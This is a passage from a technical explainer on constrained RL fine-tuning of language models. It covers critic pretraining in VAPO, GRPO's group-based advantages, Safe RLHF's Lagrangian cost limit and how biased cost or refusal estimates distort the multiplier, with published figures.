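The table has no run that omits only the pretraining. *VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, reports one. VAPO adds five further changes to PPO and scores 60 on the 2024 exam. Without value pretraining it reached only 11, close to ordinary PPO's 5. Removing the separate weights lowered the score to 33, and removing any one of the other changes lowered it by 5 to 15 points.

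VAPO's formula for w helps to explain why the critic matters so much. For an answer of l tokens, the policy update uses

w = 1 − 1/(0.05 l),

which is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. At either length, the final reward has a direct weight of about two billionths in the first token's advantage. The model learns how to begin its reasoning almost entirely from the critic.

VAPO's critic trains for 50 steps before the policy changes. If those steps use the same batches as later training, the critic sees about 410,000 answers. A language model can produce that many answers far more easily than a robot can drive that many episodes. More critic pretraining was not clearly better in the VC-PPO tests. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop from 30.1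 to 25.1, but an exam year has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one or two problems.

In Wexler and colleagues' robot experiments, PPO did not collapse when it started with a good policy and a new critic. The copied reward model may explain why language models behave differently, because its errors all push the policy in the same direction.

### Advantages from a group of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the problem by having no critic, which also saves the cost of training a second large network. For each prompt, the model writes G answers and a scorer gives them the rewards R₁ to R_G. As Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set it out, the advantage of answer i is

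A_i = (R_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The group's average reward replaces the critic's prediction. It doesn't depend on an untrained network, so it is as reliable at the first update as at the last. But it is noisy because it comes from few answers. If the model solves a problem half the time, the standard error is 0.125 with 16 answers and 0.25 with four. Every token in an answer also receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a mistaken step if the final result is right.

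Rare harm is harder to learn from because the agent receives only occasional, large corrections. If 3 per cent of the answers to a prompt are harmful, 61 per cent of groups of 16 will contain no harmful answer. Every cost in such a group is zero, so the group adds nothing to the cost part of the update. If one answer in 16 is harmful, dividing by the small standard deviation raises that answer's cost advantage to 3.9, compared with 1 for each harmful answer when half the group is harmful.

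In the AIME results, an inaccurate critic was much worse than no critic, and a pretrained critic was somewhat better than no critic. The experiments had no safety constraint, however, and ByteDance produced both sets of results.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained approach to language models. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

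Training then follows PPO-Lagrangian, with a limit d on the average cost score, except that it updates the multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (average cost − d),

where α is a learning rate and the average is a moving one. The multiplier started at 0.5 or 1, compared with 0.001 in Ji and colleagues' robot experiments, so cost had a substantial weight from the first update.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, which initially gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts, in three rounds. In each round they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to defeat the latest model.

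| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average cost score | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cost model: safety labels predicted correctly | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Cost model: pairs ranked correctly | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Main change in the policy's answers | lower cost | fewer harmful answers | higher reward, harm still low |

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, according to human labels. Human evaluators also found the final model considerably more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adaptive multiplier.

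The limit on the average score does not directly limit how often the model gives harmful answers. A policy that gives one harmful answer in ten can satisfy the constraint, since nine answers scoring −4 and one scoring +6 average exactly −3. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence.

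### A wrong cost model

The wheeled robot's simulator correctly records whether the robot is in a hazard. In Safe RLHF, the recorded cost is a cost model's estimate, which may be too low for a harmful answer. The critic may also mispredict that estimate.

Training on more of the policy's answers can correct the critic, as value pretraining does for reward, but not the cost model, which stays fixed while the policy trains. If the cost model scores some kind of harmful answer as harmless, even a perfect critic reproduces the mistake, and the multiplier is updated from the same wrong scores. Further training may make such answers more common if they earn high rewards. A developer can find out which component is wrong by comparing the critic's predictions with the cost model's scores on new answers, and those scores with human labels. Correcting the cost model requires new labels, which is why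 Dai and colleagues' repeated rounds of annotation were valuable.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, measured the effect of biased scores. He used a version of GRPO to train a two-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The constraints allowed the model to give harmful answers to at most 10 per cent of harmful requests and to refuse at most 10 per cent of legitimate ones. A second, frozen model estimated both rates. If its estimate of a rate is too high by b, the multiplier can settle only where the true rate is d − b, where d is the limit on that rate.

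For refusals, the bias b was 0.16, so the multiplier would have stopped rising only at a refusal rate of −6 per cent, which is impossible. It therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, although the true rate was only about 2 per cent. As a result, the limit on harm had little effect. The model gave harmful answers to 11.9 per cent of adversarial test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent without any limits. More training did not remove the bias, which stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 in every quarter of a training run.

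The bias in the harm estimate changed as the policy changed. It averaged only −0.02 over a run but was −0.24 early in training, when a measured harm rate of 10 per cent corresponded to a true rate of 34 per cent.

Han corrected both estimates with a few hundred labelled answers from training, and the share of harmful answers fell to 6.1 per cent. The labels came from another language model. In a check of 200 answers, this model flagged 72 per cent of those that a human annotator considered harmful, so the true rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat higher. Han reports that an AI agent wrote and ran the code for the experiments.

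### Cost and the multiplier during training

GRPO can also cancel the multiplier. Suppose two answers to a harmful request have estimated harm of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) × harm. With λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and with λ = 4 they are 0 and −2. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. In Han's runs with this version, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2 per cent of test answers were harmful, compared with 8.9 per cent without a limit.

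Girgis and colleagues solve this by standardising reward and cost separately before applying the multipliers. With this change and the corrected estimates, Han's figure fell to 4.8 per cent.

Even then, the multiplier takes time to have an effect. In an 80-step run by Han with a limit of 5 per cent and a different scorer, measured harm was still 9 per cent near the end, and the multiplier was still rising. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a run of 20 steps with 16 examples each, in which the multiplier rose while cost exceeded the limit and then fell. But that run started from a model already trained with a fixed penalty on cost, so much of the early phase was over.

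Early estimates may also influence the final result. In three of Han's runs with a limit of 10 per cent, the early harm estimates were 20, 26 and 36 per cent, and the limit reduced harmful test answers by 0.2, 4.6 and 5.7 percentage points respectively. Each update used only 32 answers. Even if all 32 had been replies to harmful requests, a measured rate of 26 per cent would have a standard error of nearly 8 points. A low early estimate could therefore keep the multiplier too small for much of a short run, but three runs are too few to establish this.

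Girgis and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of constrained training with and without a critic. They trained models of three sizes on school mathematics, with constraints on the correctness and form of the answer. The table shows results after training.

| Parameters | Correct, PPO-Lagrangian | Correct, constrained GRPO | Right format, PPO-Lagrangian | Right format, constrained GRPO |
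|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 71.2% | 88.6% | 95.3% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 80.2% | 75.9% | 98.7% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 88.7% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The version with a critic was clearly worse at the two smaller sizes and about equal at the largest. On a driving benchmark, it avoided collisions in 98.6 per cent of real scenes, compared with 95.7 per cent without a critic, but it left the drivable area more often.

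A new violation can also appear partway through training, as it did in the driving run without a critic. The model learned to stay within the drivable area over about the first 1,000 steps. At about 2,500 steps, its collision record had worsened, and the multiplier for collisions rose sharply in response.
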